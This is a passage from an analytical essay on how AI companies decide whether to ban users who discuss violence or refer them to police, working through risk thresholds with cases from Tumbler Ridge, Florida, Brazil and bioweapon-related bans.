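Much of the most alarming evidence also dates from after the ban, so OpenAI's reviewers couldn't have read it in June. The FBI has charged an alleged accomplice, and The Canadian Press' *New details in extensive FBI account* (2026) sets out the FBI's claims, which no court has tested. The FBI alleges that the two discussed possible locations in August 2025, and that the shooter said about six months before the attack that she was hiding stolen guns in preparation. The Canadian Press' *A timeline before and after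 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026) reports that they exchanged almost 74,000 texts from 1 August 2025 until the day of the killings.

Critics have better evidence in the opinion of the employees who wanted to call the police, because they gave it before the attack and hindsight can't have influenced it. To know how much weight it deserves, we would need their record in other cases. Managers should have listened if the same employees had urged 20 referrals that year and several of those users turned out to be preparing attacks, but they had some reason to discount the advice if the employees had urged 2,000 and nearly all of those users were harmless.

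Critics can also point out that the police may know things a chatbot company doesn't. The FBI complaint says the shooter had at some point been in an institution after setting her room on fire. Suppose this had already happened by June, the local police knew, and such a history is ten times as common among attackers as among other users who write about violence. If OpenAI put her risk at 1%, the police could have combined both pieces of evidence and reached about 9%. A referral can therefore be worth making even when the company's evidence is weak, as long as the police check what they already know about the user before they visit.

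Defenders can reply that referring everyone like her would do more harm than it prevented. If 10,000 users a year resembled her and 0.5% of them were dangerous, referring them all would prevent the equivalent of 14 attacks beyond what bans would prevent. It would also send the police to 9,950 harmless people, or about 710 for each attack prevented. Using the running example's estimates of harm, those 710 referrals would do about 3.5 times as much harm as one attack. If the attacks were massacres ten times as harmful, the referrals would clearly be worth making. Two sides that agreed about her chats could therefore still disagree about referral because they feared different kinds of attack.

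### What the February letter changed

O'Leary told Canada's AI minister in a letter of 26 February 2026 that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible and would now refer the account. An action threshold depends on the event, its estimated probability, and the benefits and drawbacks of acting. O'Leary didn't specify in the letter which of these had changed.

The event whose probability reviewers estimate probably changed if they had previously required a target, means and timing, since removing those conditions makes it broader. But the event may have stayed the same while reviewers learned to estimate its probability better. Suppose that 50% of future attackers leave these details out of their chats, as do 90% of harmless users who write about violence. The omission then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.56 (50/90), so a user who would otherwise be at 3% falls to 1.7%, which is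 only slightly reassuring. A reviewer who won't refer anyone without these details acts as if the omission reduced the odds to zero.

The mental health and behavioural experts who now help with difficult cases could improve the estimates in the same way. For instance, they may notice that a teenager's vague message is either more or less worrying than it looks.

The letter does not suggest that OpenAI had come to see wrongful referrals as less harmful. In it, the company still describes referrals as a difficult balance between privacy and public safety. But its reasons may have changed, because the ministers had made clear that another missed attack would have serious consequences for OpenAI.

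OpenAI's later referrals could help show what changed. If the company now considers wrongful referrals less harmful, referrals should rise for every kind of user, including those who name a target but seem unlikely to act. If it broadened the event or reads missing details differently, most of the additional referrals should be of users who leave out details. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many of its referrals lacked a target, a means or a date.

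Two promises in the letter would move the referral threshold in opposite directions. OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. If this raised the share of harm that a referral prevents from 30% to 40%, the referral threshold in the running example would fall from 1.72% to 1.27%. The company also promised to get better at catching banned users who return. If a ban then prevented 5% of the harm instead of 2%, the referral threshold would rise from 1.72% to 1.92% and the ban threshold would fall to 0.25%. Enforcing bans better is therefore a reason to ban more people and, other things equal, to refer slightly fewer.

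The claim that OpenAI would now refer the account is hard to assess, because the people who made it knew what the user had done. A fairer check would mix her June file with several hundred others, remove the names, and give them to reviewers who don't recognise the case. The number of other files they referred would matter as much as whether they referred hers, because criteria that flagged her file along with half the harmless ones would be a poor improvement.

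O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", so the new criteria may have been in force before the shooting. If so, the shooter's account already qualified for a referral before the attack. The letter says OpenAI would refer the account if the company discovered it today, but doesn't mention a search through older bans.

A deployer that lowers its referral threshold should search its past cases for users whose estimated risk lies between the new threshold and the old one. It didn't refer them because they fell below the old threshold, and that reason no longer holds. Some of the evidence will be stale, and a user who was furious in June may have calmed down by November, so the deployer would need to estimate each risk again. But it would be working from existing files that reviewers have already read once.

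Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The apology doesn't settle whether the decision was wrong on the evidence available in June, because people can reasonably regret a decision they would make again with the same information.

### Bioweapon questions, Florida and Brazil

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that users had been banned over bioweapon questions without being reported to the police. A wide ban-only range is easier to defend here than for shootings, because someone trying to make a biological weapon may depend on the model's help. If a ban prevents 50% of the harm and a referral 60%, and the other figures are the same as in the running example, the deployer should ban at a probability of 0.02% or higher and refer at 4.7% or higher. The odds at the referral threshold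 are about 240 times those at the ban threshold, compared with 1.8 times in the running example.

The level of the referral threshold is harder to defend. If a biological attack did 100 times as much harm as the running example's attack, the ban threshold would fall to about 0.0002% and the referral threshold to about 0.05%. A deployer that banned a user without telling the police would then have to put the chance of an attack below about 1 in 2,000. If a ban prevented only 5% of the harm because most banned users could switch to another company's model, the deployer would have to put the chance below about 1 in 11,000. Many people who ask about pathogens are students or just curious, so even these estimates may be reasonable for most banned users. They are less reasonable for someone who has also bought equipment.

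Anthropic's referral in Florida followed much more explicit messages. On 26 September 2026 a woman allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’: Anthropic flags Claude chat to police* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's human reviewers alerted the authorities, who arrested her at home without incident. She later said she uses AI like a "diary".

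Her messages named a target and a weapon, which the Tumbler Ridge user's June messages may not have done in a way that reviewers found credible. Anthropic could therefore have reached the opposite decision from OpenAI even with the same referral threshold.

The outcome of the Florida case won't show whether Anthropic's estimate was right. Prosecutors charged the woman under a law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. A conviction would establish that she made a threat, but not that she would have carried it out. If she was only venting, the referral led to an arrest and a felony charge against someone who was no danger, which is far more harmful than an awkward conversation on a doorstep. A deployer that sets its threshold expecting only such a conversation will underestimate the harm of a false alarm.

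Rijo describes how, in the Brazilian case that OpenAI cites, the FBI passed the company's information about the farmer to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. When the authorities released him, they forbade him to approach the son he had allegedly planned to kill. That restriction could prevent harm that a ban from ChatGPT couldn't, so a referral adds much more than a ban in a case like this. But each agency that handles the information can lose context. The farmer's lawyer complained that investigators never received ChatGPT's replies, which is a reason to send enough of the conversation for someone to judge the user's intent.

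In both the Florida and Brazilian cases, the user allegedly identified the intended victims. Both cases might well have met criteria that required a target, so neither shows what OpenAI's more flexible criteria add. A referral of someone who had never mentioned a target, means or date would be a better test of the flexible criteria.
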